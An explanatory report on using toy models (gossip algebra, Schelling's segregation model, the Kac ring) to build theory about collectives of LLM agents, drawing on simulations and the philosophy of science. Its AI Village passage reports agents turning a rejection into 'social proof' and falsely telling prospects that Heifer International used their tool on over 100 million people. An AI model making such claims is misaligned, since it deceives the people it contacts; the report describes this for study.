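# Toy models as a way to build theory about groups of AI agents

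## What a toy model is and why AI agent collectives call for theory

A toy model is a highly simplified model, small enough for a person to understand completely, that a researcher builds to learn something about a more complex system. Physicists, economists and biologists have long used toy models. This report is about toy models of groups of AI agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions, often with a memory and with tools such as a web browser. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, divide such an agent into a role, perception, planning, memory and execution. An agent collective is a group of AI agents that affect one another's behaviour, so a researcher can know each member well and still not know what the group will do.

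### One question, studied three ways

Suppose agents trade favours in pairs, any agent can cheat its partner, and a victim can warn others. Does this gossip keep the agents honest as the group grows?

A few lines of algebra give one answer. Suppose partners meet at random in a group of N agents, and each victim warns four others. The chance that the cheat's next partner is one of those four is 4/(N − 1), which is one half in a group of nine, 4% in a group of 101 and 0.08% in a group of 5,001. Now suppose a cheat gains 1 unit by cheating and loses 10 units if a warned partner turns it away. Gossip deters cheating when the expected loss, 10 × 4/(N − 1), is greater than 1, which is true in any group smaller than 41. Because the limit follows from explicit assumptions, it is easy to see what would change it. For example, it would be 81 if victims warned eight agents. The algebra does not show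 whether an LLM agent would act on a warning.

A researcher could instead give several thousand LLM agents a prompt, a memory and a message channel, let them trade, and count how often they cheat. The language model then produces the response to a warning, so the researcher doesn't have to guess it. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) combined simple equations with runs like this and found that the reach and lifetime of messages determine the population size at which gossip fails.

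Another approach is to watch agents that are already at work. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents share a group chat, each with its own virtual computer and memory file, and pursue open-ended goals for eight hours a day. During a project on global poverty, the agents pitched a benefits checker to the nonprofit Heifer International and received a polite, probably automated, rejection. They recorded it as "social proof". By the end of the campaign they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The agents sustained a falsehood by talking to one another, which the algebra above does not capture. But nobody can replay the same month in the Village with 270 agents, and Kozobarich calls it closer to a field site than to a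 controlled experiment.

### Toy models and their neighbours

In the broadest sense, a model is a simpler thing that a researcher studies in place of the thing of interest. 4gravitons' *Toy Models*, a physicist's blog post, uses "toy model" almost as broadly, for theories with easier mathematics than the real ones and for real things that are easier to handle, such as fruit flies. For agent collectives, a narrower sense is more useful, in which a toy model must be tractable. This means that a researcher can solve it mathematically, or that it is simple enough for a researcher to trace every result to an assumption.

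A toy model need not be an equation. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individuals follow stated rules while the researcher observes the group. It can be a toy model if it has two or three rules, but not if it has a hundred fitted parameters. A generative simulation is an agent-based simulation in which language models, rather than fixed rules, decide what the agents do. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for using language models, which is that people talk to each other in words, while older models of opinion represent a person's view as a number and a conversation as an equation.

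A toy model also differs from an approximation, which comes with a method for improving it, as the commenter larkoski explains under the 4gravitons post. Physicists cannot fully solve the theory of the strong nuclear force, but they can calculate the first term of a series and know how to calculate the next one. They also learn things that help with real problems from a toy model called N=4 super Yang–Mills, even though it does not describe the universe and no series of corrections leads from it to a theory that does. The gossip formula is a toy model in the same sense, because it has no next term that would add the behavioral tendencies of a particular language model.

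Unlike a toy model, a benchmark measures how well a system performs on a fixed set of scored tasks, without proposing a mechanism for the result. A small LLM experiment, such as five agents in a chat room, is easier to mistake for a toy model because it is small. But nobody can trace what the agents do to a stated assumption, since most of what drives them is inside the language model. The experiment is a toy model in the wide sense, as a fruit fly is, but in the narrow sense it is a measurement. Such measurements are often useful, and can supply the quantity that the gossip algebra left open.

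### The large simulations that already exist

Large simulations of AI agents already exist, so the advice to build theory before them comes too late if taken literally. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated X and Reddit with up to a million LLM agents. Piao and colleagues built AgentSociety, an artificial city with homes, jobs and prices, to study topics such as polarization, basic income and hurricanes. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presented Light Society, a framework for simulations on a still larger scale. In all three projects, the agents stand in for people.

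In *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) distinguish that use of AI as a replica of people from the study of AI agents as social actors in their own right. There is much less work of the second kind. One example is *Emergence World*, a paper from the company Emergence AI, in which Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated town with more than 120 tools, three kinds of persistent memory, live news and a voting system.

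| System | Source | Agents | What the agents stand for | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Society | Guan and colleagues | 1 billion | People from a values survey | 100 rounds of persuasion |
| OASIS | Yang and colleagues | 1 million | Social media users | 60 steps of 3 minutes |
| AgentSociety | Piao and colleagues | Over 10,000 | Members of a human society | About 500 interactions per agent per day |
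| Emergence World | Akkil and colleagues | 10 per world | Themselves | 15 days |
| AI Village (live, not simulated) | Kozobarich | 27 | Themselves | Over a year |

Reported population sizes can overstate how much LLM agents do in a simulation. In the million-agent run of OASIS, an ordinary user was active with probability 0.01 at each step. Over 60 steps, that is 0.6 turns per user on average, and if the draws are independent, about 55% of the million never did anything. In Light Society, Guan and colleagues replaced most LLM calls with a surrogate, a model that stands in for an LLM agent and needs less computation. Their surrogate was a small neural network trained on samples of LLM behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off between the number of agents and the accuracy of each one, since computing power and run time limit both. So the largest generative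 simulations already rely on simplified agents. A surrogate is not a toy model, however, because its makers fitted it to imitate LLM behaviour and nobody can identify a mechanism by inspecting it.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have validated a large simulation of AI agents as themselves, with tools, long memory and real tasks, by comparing its output with the behaviour of a real agent collective. Emergence World has the tools and the memory but only ten agents in each world. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, but they report figures from one representative run and do not check the results against deployed agents. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) has 50 agents that write their own memories and choose when to post, message or stop, but each plays a fixed persona. Moltbook, a social network for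 agents only, has reportedly drawn tens of thousands of them, but it is a live site, not a simulation. Even for simulations in which agents stand in for people, Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, find no standard way to evaluate group-level results.

In this sense, "before" still applies in late 2026. Large simulations and real agent collectives both exist, but researchers lack a large simulation of such collectives that anyone has good reason to trust.

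### What a run costs and what it leaves open

A single run can be fairly cheap. *CityReal* (2026), a paper on a city simulator, compares the costs of six systems at the prices of GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model. Simulating 1,000 agents for one day costs between $3.46 and $23.60, with AgentSociety at $4.82. Costs grow roughly in proportion to the population, so simulating 10,000 agents for a month on AgentSociety would cost about $1,450. At a larger scale, the million-agent experiment in OASIS used 24 Nvidia A100 data-centre processors for up to a week to simulate three hours.

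The expense comes from repeating runs. To learn how gossip depends on the number of agents a victim warns, a researcher might test eight different numbers, with 25 runs for each. Those 200 runs would cost about $290,000 at AgentSociety's rate for a month with 10,000 agents. Agents with real tools and a stronger model would presumably cost more. Small groups can be expensive too. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studied how LLM agents' values shape their communities, used 1.32 billion tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) over 312 runs with about 16 agents alive at each step. AgentSociety could simulate 1,000 people for 88 days with that many tokens.

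Prices may well fall, and an argument for theory that rested on cost alone would fall with them. The harder problem is to say what a finished run means. In one OASIS experiment, Yang and colleagues showed agents false posts that started with one like, one dislike or neither, and scored how strongly the agents' comments disagreed with the post. With 100 agents the three groups of posts scored alike. With 10,000 agents, posts that began with a dislike drew significantly more disagreement. It is tempting to conclude that herding needs a crowd. But the small population wrote about 14 new comments per step and the large one 1,393, and at least three explanations fit:

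- Each agent in the large population could read far more disagreement before it wrote anything.
- The agents ignore a lone dislike and respond only when many others have objected.
- Herding was there all along, and 14 comments a step were too few to reveal it.

Wu and Xiao argue more generally that when a result changes with population size, the mechanism's reach may have changed, the agents may not be using the information they receive, or the measurement may have created the change. A curve of group behaviour against group size cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters when scaling up to a million agents, because there is reason to expect more herding at that size if reach explains the change, but not if the small sample hid the effect.

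Emergence World has the same difficulty with far fewer agents. Akkil and colleagues gave five worlds identical rules and varied only the language model. Two of the worlds ended with no survivors. In the Grok 4.1 Fast world, violence and arson broke out and all ten agents were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini world had almost no crime and held no votes. Survivor counts alone would not distinguish these two worlds. The logs record the differences, but they do not show which of the tools, memories, rules or news items mattered. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that with live data switched on, long-run behaviour "cannot be cleanly attributed to any single internal feedback loop". They can switch the live data off, but that removes only one of many possible causes.

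Generative simulations have partly lost a safeguard that earlier simulations had. Holme and Tsvetkova quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who argued in 1963 that a simulation forces a theorist to be complete, because a program that lacks a necessary mechanism will not run. An LLM agent runs even if the researcher forgets to specify how agents weigh a rumour, because the language model fills the gap with something plausible. Li and Tao point out that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. The researcher therefore ends up with a working simulated society without knowing which mechanisms made it work.

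### The claim

This report examines the claim that researchers who study agent collectives should build theory with toy models before they run large, realistic simulations.

Theory-making can be separated from theory-testing. Theory-making means stating a mechanism precisely and working out what follows from it before collecting new data. Theory-testing means comparing what a theory implies with observations that could count against it. The gossip algebra is an example of theory-making because it puts the limit at 41 agents without running any.

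A small model can also guide a later simulation. A researcher could start with groups of 20, 40 and 80 agents, which fall on both sides of the predicted limit and need far less computation than a group of 10,000. The researcher would record how often agents cheated and whether each partner had received a warning. If cheating did not rise with group size, those records would help show whether the warnings had travelled further than the model assumed or the agents had responded to them differently.

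Someone could accept the first part and reject the second. We can always derive consequences from assumptions, but their usefulness depends on whether the toy model kept the features that matter. With LLM agents, it is fair to worry that nobody knows which features those are until they have watched a realistic collective at work.

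## What a very simple model can teach

Most of a toy model's assumptions are false of the real system, so it is reasonable to ask how anyone learns from one. The usual test case is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which philosophers of science still argue about. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked what happens to a mixed population when each person cares a little about the colour of their neighbours. He had no computer. He worked out the first version on paper, with plus signs and zeros along a line (Hayes, 2013).

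### Ten agents in a row

A smaller version of the same game has ten agents of two kinds, X and O, in a row. An agent's neighbours are the two nearest agents on each side, or fewer near the ends. An agent is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. Discontented agents take turns from left to right, and each moves to the nearest gap where it would be content, while the others shift to make room. If an agent has become content by the time its turn comes, it stays.

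| Stage | Row | Discontented agents | Neighbours of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | O O X O X X O X O O | 4 | 41% |
| After one move | O O O X X X O X O O | 2 | 53% |
| After two moves | O O O X X X X O O O | 0 | 65% |

At first, the agents in places 3, 4, 7 and 8 are dissatisfied, because only one of each agent's four neighbours is like itself. The X in third place moves first. It swaps places with the O on its right and now has two Xs on one side and two Os on the other, which is enough to satisfy it. The O it swapped with now has two Os on its left, so it is satisfied too and does not move on its turn. Then the O in seventh place swaps with the X on its right, which satisfies both. These two moves reduce the row from seven blocks to three, although no agent required more than half of its neighbours to be like itself.

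Schelling's own row had 70 agents, each with four neighbours on either side. At the start, 26 agents were discontented. Their moves made eight more discontented, since some lost neighbours of their own kind and others gained neighbours of the opposite kind. After a second round, everyone was content. The agents now stood in six blocks of 6 to 16, with an average of about twelve, and 81.5% of all neighbours were alike. Thirty agents had no neighbour of the other kind. This much sorting was unnecessary, because strict alternation or alternating blocks of five would also have satisfied everyone.

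### The board

Schelling then moved to two dimensions. He scattered 138 counters, half of one colour and half of another, over a board of 13 by 16 squares, leaving the rest empty. A counter's neighbours were those on the eight surrounding squares. If fewer than half of them shared its colour, he moved it to the nearest empty square where at least half would. At first, 43 counters had too few neighbours of their own colour. On average, counters of one colour matched 53% of their neighbours, and counters of the other matched 46%. When the moves stopped, those figures had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the opposite colour had risen from 13 to 54. Moving the counters in a different order from the same start segregated them even more, leaving two-thirds with no neighbour of the other colour.

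The result depends heavily on the share of like neighbours each counter requires. With equal numbers of each colour and a requirement of about one-third, Schelling found only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. With a requirement of one-half, the ratio was above four to one. He attributed the steep rise to three effects that compound one another. With a higher requirement, more counters fall short at the start, each moves to a place with more of its own colour, and each move leaves more of the others short. Later accounts often make the model sound more dramatic. For example, *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes agents who follow a 30% rule and end up segregated, but on Schelling's board with equal numbers, a requirement of that size produced little segregation.

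In another experiment, Schelling had each counter want three neighbours of its own colour in the eight surrounding squares, and treat a neighbour of the other colour the same as an empty square. The board separated about as much as it had when counters wanted half their neighbours to match, with just over 75% of neighbours alike. An observer who saw only the final pattern could not tell whether the counters avoided the other colour or merely sought their own. Someone who watched LLM agents split into cliques would have the same problem inferring what each agent had been responding to.

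### How-possibly and how-actually

The board leaves out nearly everything about a city, including income, landlords, lenders and laws. The rules give every counter full information about its neighbours' colours and let it move at any time. Schelling openly excluded organized discrimination and economic sorting from the analysis. He granted that individual choice might rank third among the causes, but added that for racial segregation "even third place deserves attention". *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short online note, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually began.

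According to Reutlinger and colleagues, a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model if the model explains the phenomenon and the scientist grasps the model, for instance by being able to picture how it behaves. They call this understanding how-actually if the explanation is true or approximately true, and how-possibly if it describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, without evidence that it does. Schelling's model gives how-possibly understanding, because it explains how a city could become segregated without anyone wanting that outcome but doesn't show whether Chicago became segregated that way.

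For them, the difference usually depends on whether the model is based on an established theory. They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed theory. One example contains only the Sun and a single planet. Newton's laws give an ellipse for the orbit, which is nearly right, and a physicist can use the same laws to add the other planets and calculate how much each will shift the result. The physics commenter larkoski would call this an approximation, but under either name the model gives how-actually understanding because the physicist can justify leaving the other planets out.

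An autonomous toy model, of which Schelling's is the standard example, has no such theory behind it. There is no general law of cities from which a researcher could work out how much Schelling's pattern would change if moving cost money. A researcher can still make an autonomous model more realistic, but only by adjusting it to data, and Reutlinger and colleagues point out that this can make the model harder to understand. They cite the sociologist Peter Hedström's simulation of youth unemployment in Stockholm, which had 87,924 agents with characteristics drawn from demographic records. It resembled its target far more closely than Schelling's model did, but they doubt that any researcher could grasp it.

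### Which kind is a toy model of AI agents?

A toy model of an agent collective is autonomous at present, because there is no established theory of such collectives for it to be based on. Borrowing mathematics from a successful science does not change this. Reutlinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model of incomes by the physicists Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, who treated people like molecules in a gas. Two agents meet, pool all their money and split it at random, so a pair with 30 and 70 units might end up with 12 and 88. The total never changes, just as energy is conserved when molecules collide. After many meetings, the incomes settle into a distribution that resembles the one in real economies. But the theory of gases is well confirmed only for gases, so the income model is as autonomous as Schelling's. A model that treats LLM agents as interacting magnets or colliding particles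 is autonomous for the same reason.

LLM agents, unlike city dwellers, are computer programs, and their operators have the complete code. In principle, everything an agent does follows from the code, the trained weights, the random draws and the inputs, but nobody can derive a simple rule of behavior from a set of weights. The closest parallel in physics is probably the MIT bag model, which pictures a particle such as a proton as a hard sphere with quarks moving freely inside. Physicists have the underlying theory of the strong force, but at low energies they can solve it only with large computer simulations that are themselves hard to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues describe the bag model as inspired by that theory without being a model of it, and they leave open what kind of understanding it gives.

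AI agents are a better subject for toy models than people in one respect, because the engineers who build a collective can make some of the model's assumptions true. In the gossip calculation, for example, random meetings and a fixed number of warnings would be unrealistic assumptions about a city. In a collective that runs on one scheduler and one message system, engineers can implement both in a few lines of code. It remains doubtful whether a warned agent acts on the warning. So a toy model of AI agents should count as how-possibly by default, but the part that needs evidence may be quite small. Reutlinger and colleagues leave room for this, since they claim only that some autonomous models fail to give how-actually understanding.

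### Showing that a mechanism is sufficient

One use of how-possibly understanding is to show that a mechanism is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the phenomenon without other causes. On Schelling's board, freedom to move and a mild demand for similar neighbors are enough to produce strong segregation. This is hard to establish by observing a city, where many causes operate together and nobody can isolate one.

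A very simple model also gives later researchers something to build on. The income model assumes that people stake all their money on every transaction, which is obviously false. Other researchers therefore let each agent hold back a fraction as savings, and Reutlinger and colleagues report that the revised model matched income data more accurately. The researchers could see which assumption to change because the model made so few, and this would have been much less clear in Hedström's model with its 87,924 agents.

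### Refuting a general claim

A toy model can refute a claim that something always or necessarily happens by supplying a single counterexample. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Rubin and Šešelja discuss how much such counterexamples can show. One of Rubin's examples concerns the belief that industry money corrupts science by corrupting scientists, which leads people to propose remedies such as ethics training and declarations of interest. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner built a model in which no scientist ever changes method. Some already use legitimate methods that happen to favour industry. Companies fund those scientists, who become more productive and train more successors in the same methods. The field comes to favour industry even though every scientist remains honest.

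A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 20% of laboratories use the favourable method, and funding lets each of them train 1.5 successors for every one that another laboratory trains. The ratio of favourable to other laboratories starts at 0.25 and grows by half each generation. After four generations it is about 1.27, so 56% of laboratories use the method. The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents if operators copied the most productive ones. A habit that happened to correlate with productivity could spread through the population without any agent changing its behaviour, so testing individual agents for changes in behaviour would miss the spread.

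Rubin argues that a model is needed even though the explanation in words seems convincing. A sceptic will want to know exactly how a field can drift when nobody in it does, and anyone who spells out the details has more or less built a model already.

In another of Rubin's examples, which bears directly on agents that share messages, more communication can give a group worse beliefs. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled a community that chooses between two theories. Each member tests the theory it currently favours, gets results that depend partly on luck, and also sees the results of the members it is connected to. As Pesonen explains in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, if everyone is connected, an early run of bad luck for the better theory can persuade the whole community to abandon it, after which nobody tests it again. With fewer connections, the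 misleading results don't reach everyone, and a few members continue with the better theory long enough to win over the rest.

The Holman and Bruner model shows that science could drift towards industry's interests even if industry corrupts no one. This refutes the claim that such drift is possible only through corruption, but Rubin seems to go too far when she says the model shows the belief about corruption to be false. If the belief is about how industry has in fact influenced science, in medicine for example, the model gives a reason to check it but does not settle whether it is true. Rubin partly concedes this when she says that a counterexample's seriousness depends on how plausible the model's assumptions are and how well its result survives changes to them.

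### Supplying concepts

Some toy models are useful even though they do not represent anything. Luczak (2017) argues this in *Talk about toy models*, using the Kac ring, a toy model in the physics of heat. The ring might have 1,000 evenly spaced balls, all white at first, with marks on 100 of the 1,000 gaps between them. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise, and a ball that crosses a mark switches between white and black.

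Suppose that at every step a tenth of the white balls and a tenth of the black balls cross a mark. Then the white surplus (white balls minus black balls) is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 each time. After ten steps it has fallen to about 11% of its original size, and the ring is roughly 55% white. The ring seems to be settling permanently at an even mixture, as hot coffee settles at room temperature, but after 1,000 steps it is all white again. By then each ball has gone all the way round and crossed every mark once, and its hundred changes of colour cancel out.

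So the assumption must eventually fail. It treats a ball's colour as unrelated to the marks ahead of it, even though the colour depends on the marks the ball has already crossed. No gas consists of balls on a ring, but a student who works through the example learns exactly what it means to assume that a system has forgotten its past, and how that assumption can be very accurate for a long time and still be false. This is relevant to equations for agents with persistent memory.

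Pesonen makes a related argument about models of scientific communities, including Zollman's. He thinks they are useful mainly because working with them gives researchers concepts and intuitions for group behaviour that is hard to imagine unaided, and less for prediction or accurate representation. A simple model spreads these concepts and intuitions more easily than an intricate simulation because it is easier to explain and adapt. He also warns that when a community has little data, its theories and models can start to reinforce each other, and researchers may keep varying one familiar template.

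### The dispute over minimal models

Some philosophers argue that simple models can provide more than how-possibly understanding. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that a minimal model, which keeps very few features of its target, can explain real behaviour because the details it omits make no difference to that behaviour. One of their examples is a lattice gas, in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and bounce off each other according to a few rules. The model reproduces the way fluids flow through a pipe, even though no real fluid is like that. On their account, the explanation comes from showing that the systems in a very large class, including water and the lattice gas, all flow in the same way whatever their particles are like, and not from the resemblance alone.

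The argument for a very simple model is strong when someone has shown that the details it leaves out don't matter. For fluids, physicists have mathematical methods for identifying which details stop mattering at large scales. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that the same can be shown for Schelling's model, because one would have to show that income, for instance, makes no difference to segregation, and income very likely does. For LLM agents, the question has to be settled by measurement, and researchers have begun to identify conditions under which the details of individual agents stop mattering.

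In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, Roberto Fumagalli (2015) rejects the wider idea that minimal models teach us about real systems. He complains that defenders of this idea never explain which properties of a minimal model are supposed to produce the learning, and he holds that the model has to come with true information about the target from some other source. From Schelling's board alone, for example, we learn that counters under certain rules form clusters. To conclude anything about the residents of Chicago, we need to know from some other source that they resemble the counters in the relevant ways.

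One reply is that we can learn what is possible without any such resemblance. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has argued that Schelling's model gave people good reason to be less confident that segregation must result from strong racist preferences. Gelfert (2019), in *Probing Possibilities*, similarly argues that toy and minimal models help us learn what could exist as well as what does, and that we should not judge them mainly by how accurately they represent a particular system. This reply is right in one sense of "possible", since the board proves that the outcome is consistent with mild preferences and free movement. But whether the outcome is possible for real people, with their actual habits and budgets, depends partly on facts about those people, and there Fumagalli's demand for outside information seems fair.

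A second reply is to accept much of the objection and ask how strong the link between the model and the world has to be. Rubin thinks it can be enough that the agents in a model seem to behave as we believe real people do. Dunja Šešelja is more cautious. She notes that Schelling's result survives many changes to the model, but that this robustness cannot by itself connect the model to a real city, since all the variants may share the same false assumption. She holds that a model that has passed only a basic plausibility check supplies hypotheses worth pursuing, and that researchers have to establish the link by other means.

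Very simple models sometimes help us learn about the world. Šešelja gives the example of a model by Bruner in which members of a minority end up disadvantaged merely because their group is smaller. Mohseni and colleagues later ran an experiment with people and found evidence for the same effect. Fumagalli could fairly say that we learned about the world from the experiment, but the idea of looking for this effect came from the model.

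Of the uses described above, the objection applies most directly to showing that a mechanism is sufficient. The proof that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation on a board still holds, but claiming the same of a city requires independent evidence about that city. Whether the objection applies to a counterexample depends on the claim being disputed. One run of the board can refute the claim that strong segregation logically requires strong preferences, but only evidence from actual cities can refute a claim about what has happened in them. The objection does not apply when a model is used to supply concepts. The Kac ring has no real target, so there is no link to establish, although anyone who applies its lesson to a particular gas or group of agents is making a new claim that needs its own support.

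The missing evidence is often easier to get for LLM agents than for city residents. In the gossip example, a researcher can warn an agent about a trading partner, offer it a trade with that partner, and count how often it refuses over a few hundred trials. If it nearly always refuses, the doubtful assumption has some support. If it refuses half the time, the researcher can put that figure into the algebra. The cheat's expected loss from each warned partner then falls from 10 units to 5, and gossip deters cheating only in groups smaller than 21, down from 41. These trials would not show whether the agent refuses at the same rate in a running group, where the warning is one message among hundreds and may be several days old.

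## The case for making theories before testing them

The refusal trials are worth running because the gossip algebra had already singled out one assumption as doubtful. Psychologists have worked out the general argument for this order, mostly because they were unhappy with their own field. It goes roughly like this:

1. Theories stated only in words are usually too vague to test.
2. Stating a theory formally exposes contradictions and hidden assumptions, and it is cheap.
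3. In a young field, tests are expensive or not yet possible.
4. So researchers should develop some theory before they test it.

### Theories in words

The verbal theory "gossip keeps agents honest" can be made precise in more than one way. In the gossip algebra, each victim warns a fixed number of agents, so gossip fails in large groups. Victims might instead post warnings on a board that a fifth of the group reads, whatever the group's size. A cheat then gains 1 unit but has a 20% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 2, so gossip works at any size. An experiment on group size couldn't count against the verbal theory, because a supporter could explain more cheating in large groups by saying the warnings hadn't travelled far enough, and could claim success if cheating didn't increase.

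Many theories in social science have this problem. *From work stress to disease* gives the example of cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their attitudes when those attitudes conflict with how they have behaved. The theory doesn't specify whether attitudes change at a constant speed or speed up and then level off. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1978 that theories in the softer parts of psychology are seldom clearly refuted or clearly successful, and instead fade away as people lose interest. In *Theory Construction Methodology*, Borsboom, van der Maas and colleagues (2021) note that such complaints have appeared regularly for a century. They cite Paul Smaldino among the scholars who suspect that weak theory contributed to psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers who repeated published experiments often failed to get the same results. They put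 much of the blame on training, which teaches every psychologist to run statistical tests but few to build models.

A theory stated in words can still make a risky prediction about the direction of an effect. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell someone that a dull task was fun. Dissonance theory implied that the students who got $1 would like the task more, because they had less excuse for lying, and they did. But theories in words rarely specify how large or fast an effect is, or where it stops. Much of what researchers want to know about agent collectives is of this kind, such as the group size at which gossip fails.

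Meehl's remedy was for theories to make risky numerical predictions. Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, disagree, and would rather test whether a system works in the way the theory describes. They borrow an example about two machines that multiply, one by ordinary long multiplication and the other by adding a number to itself repeatedly. Both give correct answers, but the machine that adds takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the time for long multiplication depends on the number of digits. The pattern of times is enough to tell the machines apart, without predicting any time in seconds. The same approach works for the gossip model. Its limit of 41 depends on invented payoffs, but with any payoffs, doubling the number of warnings should roughly double the limit.

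### The theoretical cycle

Van Rooij and Baggio describe the theoretical cycle, a series of checks for a theory that has not yet been tested by experiment. The cycle starts with a capacity, which is a fairly reliable ability to turn one state of affairs into another. A group can have a capacity too. In one of their examples, six people walk through a maze of junctions, and whenever two meet, the shorter turns left and the taller turns right. They come out in order of height, although none of them needs to know that the group is sorting itself.

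The theorist begins with an intuitive account of the capacity, then mathematically defines its inputs, its outputs and how the outputs depend on the inputs. The theorist then looks for undefined terms and contradictions, and checks whether the formal version still captures the original idea. If it doesn't, the theorist changes the idea, the formula or both. This usually takes several rounds.

The next question is whether anything real could do what the theory describes. Van Rooij and Baggio imagine an animal that leaves home, visits a set of feeding sites and returns. In their first version of the theory, the animal finds an order of visits in which the food it collects at least makes up for the total effort of travel. Five sites can be visited in 120 different orders, but 20 sites can be visited in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion orders a second would need 77 years to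 try them all. Faster methods exist, but this is a form of the travelling-salesperson problem, and every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of sites in the worst case. Van Rooij and Baggio conclude that the theory as stated is implausible.

The theorist repairs the theory by narrowing it. Perhaps the animal can plan for no more than five sites, in which case it would fail when there are too many. Or perhaps it can plan for many sites as long as each holds enough food to justify the effort of getting there, in which case it would fail when food is scarce. Without observing any animals, the theorist has discarded one theory and arrived at two that an experiment could tell apart. A similar check would raise doubts about a theory that LLM agents always settle on the best division into teams, because ten agents can divide themselves up in 115,975 ways, and 20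 agents in about 52 trillion.

Guest and Martin argue in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science* that writing a model forces researchers to specify intuitions they would otherwise never examine. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* adds that the assumptions people overlook may be conventions of their whole field.

These checks take little effort partly because they need no new data, but this also limits what they can establish. Van Rooij and Baggio seem a little generous in claiming that a theory that passes is somewhat close to the truth before any test. Ruling out impossible theories improves the odds for each of those left, but there may be a great many left, and all of them may be wrong. Formalizing also involves arbitrary choices, as they admit. They could equally have modeled their animal as maximizing food for a fixed amount of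 travel, or as minimizing travel for a fixed amount of food.

Ruling out a theory because it demands more than the agents can do is a weaker check for AI agents than for animals. A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in most cases, and an LLM agent with the right tools can call a route-planning program that handles hundreds of sites. The check also requires a researcher to know what the agents can do, and AI agents' abilities change every few months.

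### The price of a test

Repeated runs of a large simulation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while algebra costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to discard bad ideas on paper first. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* recalls the neuroscientist Larry Abbott's argument that theorists can formulate and reject models faster than any laboratory can run experiments. *Why theory matters* (Baggio, 2022) suggests that early theory may be valuable to experimenters because it keeps them from pursuing false or impossible claims. Theory can also help experimenters decide where to look. Borsboom and colleagues point out that physicists found the Higgs particle only because they knew which tiny fraction of the data from the Large Hadron Collider to analyse.

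Two systems described in June 2026 make this premise harder to defend, at least in psychology. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run the whole research process on the small question of how people judge whether a sequence of coin flips looks random. The agents wrote theories as short programs, designed experiments to distinguish between them, recruited paid participants online and revised the theories based on the results. Collecting data for a 40-person experiment took 25 to 48 minutes. The agents went through three rounds of this, and Prystawski and colleagues repeated the whole sequence three times from the same starting point. Each time, the agents ended with a theory that fitted the data better than the four they started with, though in one case only slightly.

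The three sequences led to different explanations. According to the winning theories in two of them, people compare a series of coin flips with a mental picture of a typical random one. According to the winning theory in the other, people in effect work out how likely it is that a fair coin produced the series, and distrust series with too even a balance of heads and tails. Yet the theories made similar predictions. When Prystawski and colleagues compared them two at a time, the typical difference in the predicted probability of a choice was at most 0.092. Cheap experiments had quickly produced theories that predicted choices well, but had not settled how people make those choices.

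In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built a similar system to study how people choose between products with several expert ratings. Over five cycles with 250 participants, the squared error of its best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. They argue that the main bottleneck in their field is theory-building, or turning the failures of existing models into better ones, because researchers had already automated much of the data collection.

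The premise that tests are slow and expensive no longer holds for short online tasks. Small tests on LLM agents are cheaper still, because they don't require recruiting participants. A few hundred refusal trials would cost very little. But long runs with tools and memory remain expensive, and nobody can test a kind of collective that hasn't been deployed yet, whatever the budget. The premise still holds for these cases, which include the ones that people worry about most.

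AI also makes theories faster to develop. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscientist can now describe a model in conversation and have working code in days instead of months. One researcher it invited to comment warns that a language model may write code that appears to test an idea but contains errors or assumptions that don't show in the output. That would defeat much of the purpose of formalizing a theory, which is to expose hidden assumptions. This risk is a good reason to keep models small, since a reader can check five lines of algebra but probably won't check 5,000 lines of code.

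### How much theory should come first

A theory made before testing can still start from observation. Borsboom and colleagues propose a five-step method that begins with identifying well-established phenomena that need explaining. Their example is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The usual explanation is that everyone has some level of general intelligence, which helps with all of the tests.

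The second step is to sketch a possible explanation, often by borrowing from another field. Van der Maas and others suggested in 2006 that mental abilities resemble species that help each other grow. Reading, for instance, might help a child learn arithmetic, and vice versa. In the third step, the theorist turns the sketch into equations, which in this case came from population biology.

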